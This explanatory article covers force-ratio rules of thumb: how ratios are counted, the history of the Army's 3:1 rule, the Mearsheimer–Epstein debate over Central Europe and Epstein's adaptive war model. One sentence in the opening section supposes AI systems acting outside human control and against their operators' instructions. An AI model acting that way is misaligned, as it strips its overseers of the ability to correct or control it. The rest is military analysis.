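# Force-ratio rules of thumb in conventional war and counterinsurgency

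## What a force ratio counts

A force ratio is one side's strength divided by the other's. Soldiers, staff planners and historians use it to judge how many troops a task requires or to explain the outcome of a battle. *An Examination of Force Ratios* (Christian, 2019) traces the practice to the nineteenth century. Two rules of thumb grew out of it. In conventional war, where organised armies fight over ground, an attacker supposedly needs about three times the defender's strength. In counterinsurgency, where a government and its allies fight armed rebels who live among the population, the usual figures are 10 soldiers for every insurgent, or 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. The rules may also bear on the newer question of how large an advantage people would need over AI systems that act outside human control and against their operators' instructions.

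Writers on battle put the attacker first, so 3:1 means three attackers for each defender, and 0.5:1 means the attacker has half the defender's strength. In counterinsurgency, the government's side comes first. *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes* (Yigit, 2000) uses the simplest formula, FR = A/D, where A is the attacker's total manpower and D is the defender's. Yigit adds that predicting a battle from this ratio assumes that only the forces on the battlefield influence the outcome, and that the soldiers on both sides are identical in discipline, physical strength and so on. Real battles don't satisfy either assumption very well.

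### People, weapons or units

A headcount gives a cook the same weight as a machine-gunner, but it means roughly the same thing in 1644 and in 1944. A count of weapons takes firepower into account, but someone has to decide how many rifles equal one howitzer. Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel who built models of combat from historical battles, gave each type of weapon a lethality score, combined the scores with the numbers of weapons, and adjusted the result for factors such as posture and surprise. The resulting ratio compares two estimates of fighting power.

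James Taylor, an operations researcher at the Naval Postgraduate School, concluded in a 1997 article that a pattern found with one scoring method holds only for ratios computed the same way, unless further evidence extends it to others. A rule derived by counting soldiers therefore does not automatically apply to a ratio of weighted scores, even if both ratios are 3:1. The Dupuy Institute, a research group that compiles data on past battles, later republished the article.

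Planners often count units rather than people or weapons. *Mastering the Correlation of Forces*, by Pires, Lusiani and Shawlinski, gives an example of how this can mislead. Three battalions of light infantry attack one armoured battalion, a ratio of 3:1 by units. Because the armoured battalion has far more firepower and protection, it gets a weight of 4 and each infantry battalion a weight of 1. The ratio becomes 3 to 4, or 0.75:1, which makes the attackers the weaker side. The weights are invented for illustration. The method also multiplies each unit by its current strength, so if the three infantry battalions had only 80 per cent of their soldiers, the ratio would fall to 0.6:1.

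US Army doctrine does not specify which of these counts to use. According to The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017), the staff manual of the time gave no guidance on whether to count troops or weapons, and Pires and colleagues report that the Army still prescribes no standard formula.

### Who, where and when

Whatever unit a force ratio uses, someone still has to decide which forces to count. Supply troops, headquarters clerks, a reserve thirty kilometres back, an allied division on the flank and aircraft from another command may all affect the outcome, and each can be included or left out.

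The choice of space matters even more. The local ratio is the force ratio at one point of attack, and the theatre ratio is the ratio over the whole front. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, advised commanders to bring as many troops as possible to the decisive point, which raises the local ratio there and lowers the ratio elsewhere. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published a mathematical theory of combat in 1916, explained why an attacker can do this. As Christian recounts the argument, the defender has the advantage where the two sides meet, so the attacker needs greater numbers there, but the attacker chooses the place.

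One attack can have several force ratios. The US Army's operations manual of October 2017 contains a diagram of a corps (a formation of several divisions) trying to break through on a narrow front. The Dupuy Institute's *U.S. Army Force Ratios* (2018) lists the ratios in the diagram: 3:1 for the supporting operations, 9:1 for the main effort and 18:1 for the lead battalion.

A force ratio also depends on when the troops are counted. Initial strength leaves out reinforcements, peak strength may include troops who arrived on the last day, and average strength depends on when the fighting began and ended. For this reason, the battle data Yigit uses have separate entries for initial and total strength.

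In an invented battle that combines these choices, an army of 18,000 attacks an army of 12,000 along a front of 24 kilometres. The defending general cannot tell where the main attack will come, so he spreads his troops evenly, 500 to the kilometre. This figure is a force-to-space ratio, the amount of force per length of front or area of ground. The attacker leaves 9,000 soldiers to watch 18 kilometres of the front and masses the other 9,000 against the remaining 6 kilometres, where there are 3,000 defenders. About 6,000 of the massed attackers belong to assault units, and the rest serve the guns and drive the trucks. Only 1,000 of the defenders in this sector hold the forward trenches, while the others wait behind them in reserve or with the artillery. By evening another 3,000 defenders have arrived from the quiet sectors.

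| What is counted | Attacker | Defender | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, whole front | 18,000 | 12,000 | 1.5:1 |
| Everyone in the attacked sector, at dawn | 9,000 | 3,000 | 3:1 |
| Assault units against forward trenches, at dawn | 6,000 | 1,000 | 6:1 |
| Everyone in the attacked sector, by evening | 9,000 | 6,000 | 1.5:1 |

If the attack succeeds, one historian can record it as a victory at 1.5:1 by counting the whole armies, another can record it as a victory at 6:1 by counting only the attacked sector, and both are correct. A general who applies the 3:1 rule to whole armies will wait until he has 36,000 soldiers, while one who applies it to the attacked sector already has enough.

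### Counting in an insurgency

Insurgents hold no front line and avoid being counted, so counterinsurgency has its own two measures. The tie-down ratio is the number of counterinsurgents per insurgent. Troop density is the number of counterinsurgents, soldiers and police together, per 1,000 inhabitants. Density has a practical advantage because a government usually knows the size of its population better than the size of the rebellion.

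A country with 6 million people, 40,000 soldiers, 20,000 police and 6,000 armed insurgents has a tie-down ratio of 10:1 and a density of 10 per 1,000. Counting another 6,000 people who carry messages and hide weapons for the rebels lowers the tie-down ratio to 5:1. Leaving out the police lowers the density to about 7. If the rebels are active only in provinces with 2 million inhabitants and the government sends its whole force there, the density is 30. These provinces are the area of operations, meaning the territory where the fighting takes place, which is often smaller than the country. *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues, 2010) uses the population of the area of operations and the peak size of the force, and notes that most other studies use the population of the entire country. Two researchers can thus report very different densities for the same war.

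### Planning factor, prediction, claim about losses

People use the same ratio for different purposes. A planning factor helps a staff make a first allocation of forces; it does not predict who will win. The US Army's table of minimum ratios is a planning factor. The Army's manual describes the table as "a starting point" and, as the Dupuy Institute notes, also tells planners not to base a plan on force-ratio arithmetic alone. Kneece and colleagues likewise intend their estimates for decisions about how large an army the United States should maintain, and advise against using them to plan an operation. A planning factor can be useful even if many attackers win with lower ratios. Its value depends on whether staffs that start from it make better plans, and on the consequences of sending too many or too few forces.

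A prediction based on a force ratio needs a definition of winning, such as taking the ground or making the enemy withdraw. Predictions also vary in strength. "No attacker wins below 3:1" makes the ratio a necessary condition, so a single victory at 1:1 refutes it. "Every attacker wins at 3:1 or better" makes it a sufficient condition, so a single repulse at 4:1 refutes it. "Attackers win more often at 3:1 than at 2:1" is consistent with both battles because it concerns only how often attackers win. Yigit treats the ratio as probabilistic in this sense. Arguments over the 3:1 rule often go wrong when one side cites a famous victory by an outnumbered army to refute an opponent who claimed only a tendency.

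The remaining use of "3:1" is as a claim about losses, and Christopher Lawrence of the Dupuy Institute found three incompatible versions of it. A 1958 US Army manual for umpiring exercises made casualties inversely proportional to combat power, so an attacker with a 3:1 advantage would lose a third as many people as the defender. The 1967 edition had a rule for armour alone, under which both sides lost equal numbers at 3:1. In a 1992 publication from RAND, the American research organisation, the "famous" rule was that at 3:1, against prepared defences in mixed terrain, both sides lose the same fraction of their force. If the defenders in the attacked sector of the invented battle lose 300 of their 3,000 people, the attackers lose 100 under the 1958 rule and 900 under the RAND version. All three rules are about losses rather than who wins, although a commander who expects to lose 900 people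 may well decide not to attack.

### Thresholds and gradual curves

A rule of thumb with one number can be read as a threshold, a level of force at which the chance of success jumps. Each addition of force may instead improve the odds somewhat, with no particular ratio standing out. If there is a threshold at 3:1, a general who has 2.5:1 gains little from a few more battalions unless they bring him to 3:1, and little from any beyond it. If the odds improve gradually, every battalion helps, and the right number depends on how much risk he will accept and what else those battalions could do.

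Evidence for a threshold would be a success rate that stays nearly flat up to some ratio, rises sharply between neighbouring values (2.8:1 and 3.2:1, say), and then flattens again. The sharp rise should occur at the same ratio in different wars, as long as the analyst counts forces the same way in each. A steady rise, not concentrated around any one ratio, would support a gradual curve. To tell the two apart, an analyst needs many battles with ratios just below and just above the supposed threshold.

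Sorting battles into broad groups can make a steady trend look like a threshold. Suppose the attacker's true chance of winning is 50 per cent at 1:1, 60 at 2:1, 70 at 3:1 and 80 at 4:1, with equal numbers of battles at each ratio. An analyst who sorts the battles into "under 3:1" and "3:1 or more" would find that attackers win 55 per cent of the first group and 75 per cent of the second. The 20-point gap looks like a jump at 3:1, although the chance of winning rises by 10 points at every step.

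Fitting a smooth curve can also hide a real threshold. Researchers often fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line with the formula P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx)), where P is the chance of success and x is the ratio or density. Kneece and colleagues use this method for troop density. P passes one half at x = −a/b, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. Because the formula always produces a smooth curve, a decent fit does not by itself rule out a threshold. Only a very large b, which makes the curve nearly a step, would hint at one.

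### Commanders choose their battles

Historical force ratios are distorted by a selection effect, because commanders choose when to fight and how many troops to send. Suppose ten generals each have 8,000 soldiers facing 10,000. Eight know of nothing in their favour and stay where they are. The other two attack, one knowing that the defenders are short of ammunition and the other that fog will cover the approach, and one of them wins. The record then shows one success in two attacks at 0.8:1, but if all ten had attacked, perhaps two would have won. A reader who concludes that 0.8:1 gives an even chance has mistaken the effects of the ammunition shortage and the fog for an effect of the ratio. The eight refusals do not appear in the record, because lists of battles contain only battles that took place. Such refusals were probably common, since Yigit remarks that many commanders in history chose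 to defend because they lacked superior numbers.

Selection also distorts the record at high force ratios. Generals send more troops against strong fortifications, so high ratios tend to accompany hard tasks, and success at 4:1 may look no more frequent than at 2:1. Governments reinforce when a rebellion is going badly, which can make large forces look useless or even harmful. Both practices make numbers seem less valuable than they are. State wealth and organisation have the opposite effect. A rich, well-organised state can afford more soldiers and also better training and intelligence, so a simple comparison overstates the effect of numbers by including the effects of these other advantages.

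Analysts can partly separate the effect of the force ratio from that of other conditions, such as terrain, surprise and troop quality, by comparing battles that match on those conditions. Battles in which the ratio changed by accident are more convincing evidence, when analysts can find them. For example, a storm might delay a division that both generals expected to arrive on time.

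## The versions of the 3:1 rule and where they came from

The origin of the 3:1 rule is uncertain, but Christian reports two nineteenth-century candidates. Trevor Dupuy pointed to an 1863 letter in which Abraham Lincoln argued to Henry Halleck, the Union's general-in-chief, that the ratio of forces with which the Confederates defended Richmond would also be enough to defend Washington. James Edmonds, a British official historian of the First World War, found the figure in German doctrine of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, which required 3:1 to defeat a defender with equal training, equipment and morale. Lincoln was concerned with how few defenders were enough, and the Germans with how many attackers a commander needed. Most later versions dropped the German condition that the two sides be of equal quality.

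American planners took a long time to settle on 3:1. In 1941 Major Albert Wedemeyer, who drafted the War Department's mobilisation plan, started from the assumption that an offensive usually required an overall superiority of 2:1. Reaching that ratio would have taken 700 to 900 divisions, which the Allies could not raise, so he relied on aircraft and machines instead. According to Christian, force ratios first entered Army doctrine in 1955, in a manual for the umpires who judge mock battles. Umpires were to let a unit advance only if it had decisive superiority of fire, which was generally 3:1 or 4:1, seldom less than 2:1, and 5:1 or more against defenders with good cover and clear fields of fire. These were local ratios, because umpires scored the firepower of only the units in the fight.

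General Omar Bradley thought that umpires who enforced ratios strictly had taught officers bad habits, such as failing to seize the initiative or surrendering unnecessarily. Christian's source for this complaint is a history of the years 1917 to 1945, so umpires were probably using ratios well before 1955.

The rule reached the Army's main manual, *Operations*, in the 1976 edition, which General William DePuy had rewritten for a war against a larger Soviet army in Europe. In that edition, a defending commander should accept odds of no more than 3:1 at the decisive point, while an attacker needed at least 6:1. In support of the 3:1 figure, DePuy wrote in 1979 that Army analysts working with Dupuy's battle data had arrived at 2.6, and that the Army used 3 because it was "a good round figure". *Operations* placed less emphasis on ratios after 1982, but the political scientist John Mearsheimer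 and his critics kept arguing about the rule for the rest of the decade.

### Even odds, then better than even

The Army's Command and General Staff College also continued to teach the rule. It published student workbooks in the 1980s and 1990s, and the Dupuy Institute reports that their tables became the informal basis for staff calculations. For the modern rule, the earliest printed version Christopher Lawrence knows of is in one of these workbooks, Student Text 100-9 of July 1991. According to his *The Source of the U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (Dupuy Institute, 2019), the college taught that, based on historical experience, a defender has roughly a 50-50 chance of defeating an attacker about three times as strong.

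The planning figures are older. A former officer who commented on Lawrence's article recalled that students on a 1983 staff course planned with one defender to three attackers in the main battle area, and one to six in the covering force ahead of it.

Other Army schools copied the sentence. The U.S. Army Intelligence Center and School's *Course of Action Development, Defense* (1995) includes it as a note to a table of ratios, and the next note gives the enemy's own norm for a successful attack as 5:1 or 6:1. The two notes are compatible, because if 3:1 gives an even chance, a commander who wants to be nearly certain of success needs a higher ratio.

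The U.S. Army Command and General Staff College's *Command and Staff Decision Processes* (1996) also includes the sentence, but warns that the ratios are for developing plans and "not for actual combat", and that they leave out weather, surprise, logistics, leadership, training and morale. It also says that relative force ratios "do not necessarily indicate the chance for success", which is hard to reconcile with the statement about even odds a few paragraphs earlier.

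FM 6-0, the Army's staff manual, included a stronger version of the student handouts' claim in 2014. According to the Dupuy Institute, paragraph 9-103 gave defenders "over a 50 percent probability" of defeating an attacker about three times their strength. An attacker at 3:1 had an even chance of success under the 1991 wording but was more likely than not to fail under the 2014 wording, although 3:1 was also the Army's minimum for attacking a prepared position.

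The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (FM 5-0, 2022) replaced the FM 6-0 chapter that contained the paragraph. Pires and colleagues cite a 2024 edition of FM 5-0 for the recommended planning ratios, so the ratios remain in doctrine. The 2014 wording on the defender's odds is no longer in force, but the replacement alone does not show that the Army changed its mind about those odds.

### The planning table

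Lawrence reprints the table from a draft Army publication of July 2019, where it is titled "Historical minimum planning ratios". The Army puts its own side first, so the last column below restates each ratio with the attacker first.

| Friendly mission | Friendly : enemy | Attacker : defender |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty defence | 1:2.5 | 2.5:1 |
| Deliberate defence | 1:3 | 3:1 |
| Hasty attack | 2.5:1 | 2.5:1 |
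| Deliberate attack | 3:1 | 3:1 |
| Delay | 1:6 | 6:1 |
| Counterattack | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| Penetration (lead element) | 18:1 | 18:1 |

A delaying force can accept such long odds because it gives up ground to gain time. The 1996 version does not include the 18:1 ratio for a penetration, which likely comes from the breakthrough diagram in the U.S. Army's 2017 operations manual. *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) has since replaced that manual.

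The meaning of "hasty" has also changed. In 1996 "hasty" and "prepared or fortified" described the defender's position, so an attacker needed 2.5:1 against troops who had only just dug in. In the 2019 draft "hasty" describes the attack, so a reader could conclude that a commander who attacks in haste needs fewer troops.

The staff method in the 1996 text starts with a rough count of both sides. In the college's example, a US corps of 21 brigade-sized units faces an enemy army of 26, a ratio of about 1.2:1 in the enemy's favor. The staff then compares this ratio with the table to see what kinds of operation are possible. At 1.2:1, neither side can attack everywhere at the recommended odds. The enemy has to mass its forces for a penetration, and the corps can attack only if it thins its line somewhere else.

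The planners then mark positions on the map for units two levels below their own headquarters, so a division's staff places battalions. They treat every battalion as generic, ignoring for the moment whether it has tanks. On each route the enemy might take, they put one battalion against each enemy regiment, the next larger size of unit.

This shortcut comes close to 3:1. A Soviet-style motorised regiment had three infantry battalions and one tank battalion. The college valued a US battalion with Bradley fighting vehicles at 1.00, an enemy battalion with BMP-2 vehicles at 0.70, and the regiment's T-80 tank battalion at 0.77. The regiment was therefore worth 3 × 0.70 + 0.77 = 2.87 US battalions.

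Suppose a division with ten battalions expects to face four regiments, worth roughly twelve of its battalions. Two regiments will probably come by the northern route and one each through the centre and the south. Placing one battalion against each regiment uses four battalions, and a covering force that delays the enemy at 1:6 uses two more. Four remain for depth, reserves and a possible counterattack. If the commander sends three of them north, five battalions face six there, and the ratio on the most dangerous route falls from 3:1 to 1.2:1 before counting artillery, aircraft or minefields. If the first placement had required twelve battalions, he would have known at once that he was two short and had to ask for help or take a risk somewhere. The staff then replaces the generic battalions with real ones and tests the plan in a war game.

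Lawrence stresses the same point about reinforcement. A unit that starts out facing three times its strength does not have to fight at those odds, because its commander can reinforce it, support it with fire or pull it back to better ground.

The Intelligence Center's course works through a defence in more detail. A US brigade of four heavy and three light companies faces a Soviet-style division of 51 companies, a ratio of 7.3:1 by units. The course gives each type of company a value and deducts for losses already suffered, which puts the brigade at 13.14 and the division at 52.89. The resulting ratio of 4:1 is worse than the 3:1 that the table allows for a prepared defence. But the division attacks in two waves, worth 21.54 and 31.35. If the brigade could fight them one after the other without loss, it would face 1.6:1 and then 2.4:1, both within the limit. In practice, its losses against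 the first wave will lower its score against the second.

### Winning and losing at 3:1

As a claim about winning, the rule has two versions that people often treat as one. In the popular version, 3:1 is the threshold above which an attack should succeed. The staff college's 1991 version implies that attackers at 3:1 fail half the time, so an attack at 3.2:1 would be only slightly more likely to succeed than fail. Mearsheimer narrowed the claim further, to battles in which the attacker is trying to break through.

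The threshold version has also been used to test a training model. The Dupuy Institute quotes a 2017 report on a Joint Staff model whose designers checked its results against a short list of cases, including the 3:1 rule, though agreement with the rule would show only that the model reproduces it.

The three rules about losses give very different results when 3,000 attackers face 1,000 defenders. Let the defenders lose 100.

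| Version | Attackers lost | Share of attackers | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 1992: equal fractions | 300 | 10% | 3:1 |
| Army manual, 1967, armour only: equal numbers | 100 | 3.3% | 3.2:1 |
| Army manual, 1958: attacker loses a third as many | 33 | 1.1% | 3.3:1 |

The gap between the two versions widens as the fighting goes on. Under the RAND version the ratio stays at 3:1, so the attacker keeps losing three soldiers for every defender lost, and both sides run out at the same time. Under the 1967 version the attacker's losses fall relative to the defender's as the ratio rises, to one for every two defenders lost at 4:1 and one for every three at 5:1, so the attacker loses fewer than 1,000 soldiers in destroying all 1,000 defenders.

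The 1958 version uses Lanchester's square law, under which a force's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers when both sides have equal weapons. If every soldier is equally effective, A attackers and D defenders lose people in the proportion dA/dD = D/A. Then A dA = D dD, so A² − D² stays constant. With 3,000 attackers and 1,000 defenders, it is 3,000² − 1,000² = 8,000,000. When D reaches zero, A is the square root of 8,000,000, about 2,828, so the attackers have lost 172. Real defenders give up long before the last man, but a commander relying on "the 3:1 rule" still needs to know which version he has, because one implies 172 casualties and another implies 3,000.

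Lawrence looked for all three patterns in the record and found none. He plotted force ratios against casualty ratios for 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 and for 628 engagements from 1904 to 1991. The Dupuy Institute reports that only one battle in each set came near the point where RAND expects equal fractional losses. The test is loose, because RAND's claim covers only prepared defences in mixed terrain and Lawrence included engagements of every kind. But that type of battle is common, so if the claim held for it, more than one of the 628 engagements should have landed near the point. Lawrence argues that the force ratio affects casualties indirectly, as one of several things that influence who wins, which in turn influences how many people each side loses.

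Lawrence writes that a form of the RAND version determined ground losses in JICM, a war-game model used at the Army War College, which trains colonels for higher command. He worries that officers who learn from such a model will wait to attack until they have far better odds than they need.

### A planning factor presented as history

Lawrence objects mainly to the word "historical". He argues that the ratios began as a convenient way to make a first allocation of forces, and that the Army now presents them as a finding about past battles. He considers that claim false because attackers in his modern division-level data won well over half their battles at about 3:1. He fears the claim will produce more generals like George McClellan, the Union commander notorious for waiting for reinforcements.

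The historical claim was already in the 1991 text, though, where the sentence about even odds is the reason given for placing a battalion against a regiment. The Army kept some of the warnings about how to use the table. But the claim gained authority when it moved into a field manual, and its wording became more favourable to the defender.

Lawrence calls the table's advice to place units one level below the expected enemy "not bad guidance", and there is a reasonable case for it. A tired staff can apply it in minutes with poor information. It gives a required number of battalions, which the commander can compare with the number he has before anyone becomes attached to a plan. Fastabend (1987), in *Fighting by the Numbers*, argued that the Army undervalued this sort of calculation as a complement to intuitive judgement. But Christian wants the Army to abandon force ratios as a planning shortcut,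 because officers who rely on them come to rule out options that might have worked.

If attackers do win more often than the Army's sentence implies, an attacking staff that follows the table will wait for battalions it doesn't need, and the delay may give the defender time to dig in. A defending staff that follows it will spread its first line too thin. Reserves can make up for this if they arrive in time, so the 1:3 ratio for a deliberate defence is safest for a commander who has kept some troops back and can see where the main attack is coming.

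## Mearsheimer, Epstein and the defence of Central Europe

In the 1980s the 3:1 rule entered the public debate over whether Western Europe could defend itself without nuclear weapons. NATO expected a war with the Soviet Union to begin with an invasion of West Germany. The Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies had more tanks and divisions, and NATO planned to use nuclear weapons if its armies could not hold. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their intermediate-range nuclear missiles, so the strength of the armies mattered more. If a defender could hold against three times his own strength, NATO did not need to match the Pact tank for tank.

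Most of the argument took place in the journal *International Security* between 1982 and 1989. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, opened it with his 1982 article *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe*. In 1988 Joshua Epstein, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, attacked the 3:1 rule and proposed a mathematical model to replace it, and in spring 1989 the journal printed long articles by both men. According to The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016), the exchange was part of a wider dispute over Ronald Reagan's policy toward the Soviet Union, and it ended with Trevor Dupuy defending his battle data.

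### Counting the two alliances

*U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe* (Lussier, 1988), a study for the US Congressional Budget Office, compared NATO and Warsaw Pact forces. If France and Spain fought, NATO had 2,385,000 active soldiers in its ground forces, slightly more than the 2,292,000 in the Pact forces likely to go to the central region, a front of about 800 kilometres along West Germany's eastern border. Across Europe, the Pact had 52,000 tanks and NATO had 24,250. The Pact could eventually assemble 121 divisions in the central region and NATO 72, but a Soviet tank division had only 10,500 soldiers, compared with about 16,500 in a US armoured division.

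To compare such different units, Lussier used a US Army scoring system. Army analysts scored each weapon against others of its type, so that a new M1A1 tank counted as 1.34 older M60A1s. They then pooled the opinions of military experts to weight the types, giving 94 to a tank in defence and about 4 to a rifle. A division's value in armoured division equivalents (ADEs) is the sum of its weighted scores divided by the sum for a US armoured division. On this measure the Pact had 75 ADEs and NATO 49, a ratio of 1.5:1, compared with 1.7:1 in divisions.

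These totals hold only if every division arrives. Lussier calculated the ratio for each day after the Pact began to mobilise, under three sets of assumptions.

| Assumptions | NATO starts | Who fights | Pact : NATO, in ADEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to NATO | At once | France joins; Poland and Czechoslovakia stay out | Below 1:1 for 40 days, never above 1.3:1 |
| Middle | 4 days late | All allies on both sides | 1.9:1 on day 4, 1.2:1 on day 9, then about 1.6:1 |
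| Unfavourable to NATO | 7 days late | France stays out; Poland and Czechoslovakia join | 3.7:1 in the first days, always above 1.7:1 |

Each side has the same equipment in all three cases. The cases differ in which governments join the war, how quickly NATO reacts, and how long the least prepared Soviet divisions need to get ready (90, 60 or 25 days).

### Mearsheimer's argument

Mearsheimer assumed that Soviet leaders would start a war only if they expected to win quickly and avoid a war of attrition, in which each side slowly wears the other down. NATO could therefore deter an attack by convincing them that it would prevent a breakthrough in the first weeks, even if it could not defeat the Pact.

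Mearsheimer began with the ratio of forces across the whole theatre. He argued that if NATO mobilised soon after the Pact, the Pact's lead would stay around 2:1 or lower. Lussier lists his 1983 book *Conventional Deterrence* among the studies that concluded NATO could stop an invasion if it held the Pact's overall lead to somewhere between 1.2:1 and 2:1.

A theatre ratio below 3:1 doesn't by itself protect the defender, because the attacker can concentrate his forces. Suppose 60 divisions face 30 along ten equal sectors, with three defending divisions in each. The attacker keeps three divisions opposite each of seven sectors, which is enough to pin the defenders there. That leaves 39 for the other three sectors, or 13 in each. The theatre ratio is still 2:1, but the local ratio in those three sectors is 4.3:1.

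Mearsheimer answered that the terrain limits how much force an attacker can mass in one place. Hills, forests, rivers and towns leave only a few corridors through West Germany that suit large tank forces, and each has room for a limited number of divisions abreast. Even the flat north, which planners thought the best tank country, had bogs, sinkholes, several major rivers and spreading towns, according to Lussier. If a sector in the example has room for eight attacking divisions, the other five must wait behind them. The defenders then face odds of 2.7:1 at any one time, but for longer, because the waiting divisions replace the first ones as they wear out.

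The delay gives the defender time to reinforce. Mearsheimer pictured 30 NATO brigades in the traditional pattern, two forward and one back, so 10 would be in reserve. Once NATO had identified the main attacks, other troops could move toward them, and more divisions would be on their way from the United States. He concluded that quickly overrunning NATO's defences would be "a very formidable" task.

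In *Mearsheimer's Folly*, White (2017) compared these assumptions with British government files. Mearsheimer had written that NATO would detect a full Pact mobilisation "almost immediately". In 1977 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee expected two weeks' warning at best and perhaps as little as two days. The British chiefs of staff thought in 1978 that mobilising the reserves would take 15 to 20 days.

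White also found that Mearsheimer had placed four divisions in the front line of the British sector. The real plan put two armoured divisions forward on a front of 65 kilometres and kept a third back for counterattacks. The fourth, mostly reservists with few anti-tank weapons, guarded the rear about 100 kilometres away. Twelve attacking divisions would therefore have outnumbered the forward divisions 6:1, rather than the 3:1 implied by four divisions in the line. But this correction weakens Mearsheimer's argument less than White suggests, because the argument relies on reserves, and the third armoured division was a reserve.

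The ammunition figures are more serious. In 1981 the chiefs of staff told the government that the British army in Germany could fight a conventional war for no more than four days. It had about three days' supply of the main armour-piercing round for its Chieftain tanks. A defence that ran out of shells on the fifth day would fail whatever the force ratio. The Pact had supply problems too. A US Defense Department study that Lussier cites estimated that Pact units could keep up intense combat for only five or six days, while US units could go on indefinitely if their stocks were adequate. White's evidence is therefore strongest for the British sector and weaker for the American ones.

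### Epstein's objections

In a book on the 1988 defence budget, Epstein saw no reason why NATO should fail to mount a strong non-nuclear defence, provided its allies honoured their commitments and one US division's worth of forces moved from the Persian Gulf to Europe. He disputed the rule Mearsheimer had used to reach the same conclusion.

Epstein's 1988 article, *Dynamic Analysis and the Conventional Balance in Europe*, presented nine historical battles in which the attacker broke through with less than a 3:1 advantage. He also drew on Dupuy's battle data. One sound example would be enough to refute the claim that a breakthrough requires 3:1. But nine chosen examples are very weak evidence on whether breakthroughs are rarer below 3:1, because nobody knows how many attacks below that ratio failed.

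Epstein also complained that Mearsheimer's rule was too vague to test, according to *Setting Conventional Force Requirements* (1989), a review of the debate in the journal *World Politics*. Mearsheimer had not settled which measure of force to use, whether to count the defender's reserves in the initial ratio, or what qualified as a breakthrough battle. Depending on these choices, a battle at 2.5:1 could be a counterexample or irrelevant.

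Epstein had a more basic objection, that static analysis compares the forces on hand without following what happens to them. Two armies at 3:1 may fight for a day or a month, the defender may stand or fall back, and either side may receive fresh troops. A dynamic model calculates each day's losses and movements and starts the next day from the results.

### The adaptive dynamic model

Epstein published the first version of his model in 1985. He called it adaptive because each side changes its behaviour when its losses become too high. An attacker who is losing more than he will accept slows down, and a defender in the same position retreats. *Epstein's Adaptive Model of War*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the simpler version that Epstein published in 1997, which leaves out aircraft and reinforcements. With the notation slightly simplified, these are the quantities:

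- A(t) and D(t) are the strength of the attacker and the defender at the start of day t.
- a(t) and d(t) are the fractions of their forces that the attacker and the defender lose on day t.
- ρ is the exchange rate, meaning the number of attackers lost for each defender lost.
- P(t) is the prosecution rate, the fraction of his force that the attacker is prepared to lose on day t to keep up the pace of his attack.
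- W(t) is the defender's withdrawal on day t, in kilometres, and Wmax is the farthest he can withdraw in a day.
- α and δ are the thresholds, the highest daily loss rates that the attacker and the defender will accept.

The model consists of five equations, here with ρ held constant:

- a(t) = P(t) × (1 − W(t)/Wmax)
- A(t+1) = A(t) × (1 − a(t))
- D(t+1) = D(t) − a(t) × A(t)/ρ
- P(t+1) = P(t) × (1 − a(t))/(1 − α)
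- W(t+1) = 0 if d(t) ≤ δ; otherwise W(t+1) = W(t) + (Wmax − W(t)) × (d(t) − δ)/(1 − δ)

The first equation relates the attacker's losses to the speed of the defender's withdrawal. If the defender stands still, the attacker loses the full fraction P(t). If the defender falls back as fast as he can, the fraction is zero, because the two sides are barely in contact. The second and third equations subtract each side's losses. In the fourth, the attacker presses harder the next day if his losses were below his threshold and eases off if they were above it. In the fifth, the defender stays put while his losses are tolerable and otherwise withdraws faster, with a larger increase for heavier losses.

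Suppose 300 units of force attack 100, a ratio of 3:1, and the attacker loses 1.5 units for every unit the defender loses. The attacker starts with a prosecution rate of 6 per cent. The thresholds are 7.5 per cent for the attacker and 5 per cent for the defender, and the defender can fall back at most 20 kilometres a day. Lussier used the same three limits.

On the first day the defender stands still. The attacker loses 6 per cent of 300, or 18 units, and the defender loses 18/1.5 = 12 units, or 12 per cent of his force, which is far above his threshold. On the second day he withdraws 20 × (0.12 − 0.05)/0.95 = 1.5 kilometres. The attacker's losses were below his own threshold, so his prosecution rate rises to 0.06 × 0.94/0.925 = 6.1 per cent. Because the defender is withdrawing, the attacker loses only 6.1 × (1 − 1.5/20) = 5.6 per cent.

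| Day | Attackers at start | Defenders at start | Withdrawal | Attackers lost | Defenders lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 0 km | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 282 | 88 | 1.5 km | 15.9 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 266.1 | 77.4 | 2.9 km | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 251.9 | 67.9 | | | |

If the defender had not retreated, he would have started the fourth day with 65.6 units instead of 67.9, so he gave up 4.3 kilometres to save 2.3 units. The retreat also saved the attacker 3.5 units, since the exchange rate is the same whether the defender stands or moves. Withdrawal therefore slows the fighting without improving the exchange rate. The slower pace helps a defender whose reinforcements are on the way but does little for one who has none. Even with the retreat, the force ratio worsens from 3:1 to 3.7:1.

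Biddle (1989) explains in *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness* that Clausewitz saw another reason for a defender to withdraw. An invader weakens as he advances, because he must guard his supply lines, occupy the country behind him and feed an army ever farther from its depots. The five equations leave this out, so they probably understate what a defender with room to retreat can gain.

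The model can also produce a stalemate. In one example in *Epstein's Adaptive Model of War*, each side starts with half a million. The exchange rate is 1.1, both thresholds are 10 per cent, and the attacker is initially ready to lose 20 per cent a day. His losses exceed his threshold, so he presses less hard each day. The defender falls back about 15 kilometres before stopping for good on the tenth day. By then the attacker has about 123,000 left and the defender about 158,000.

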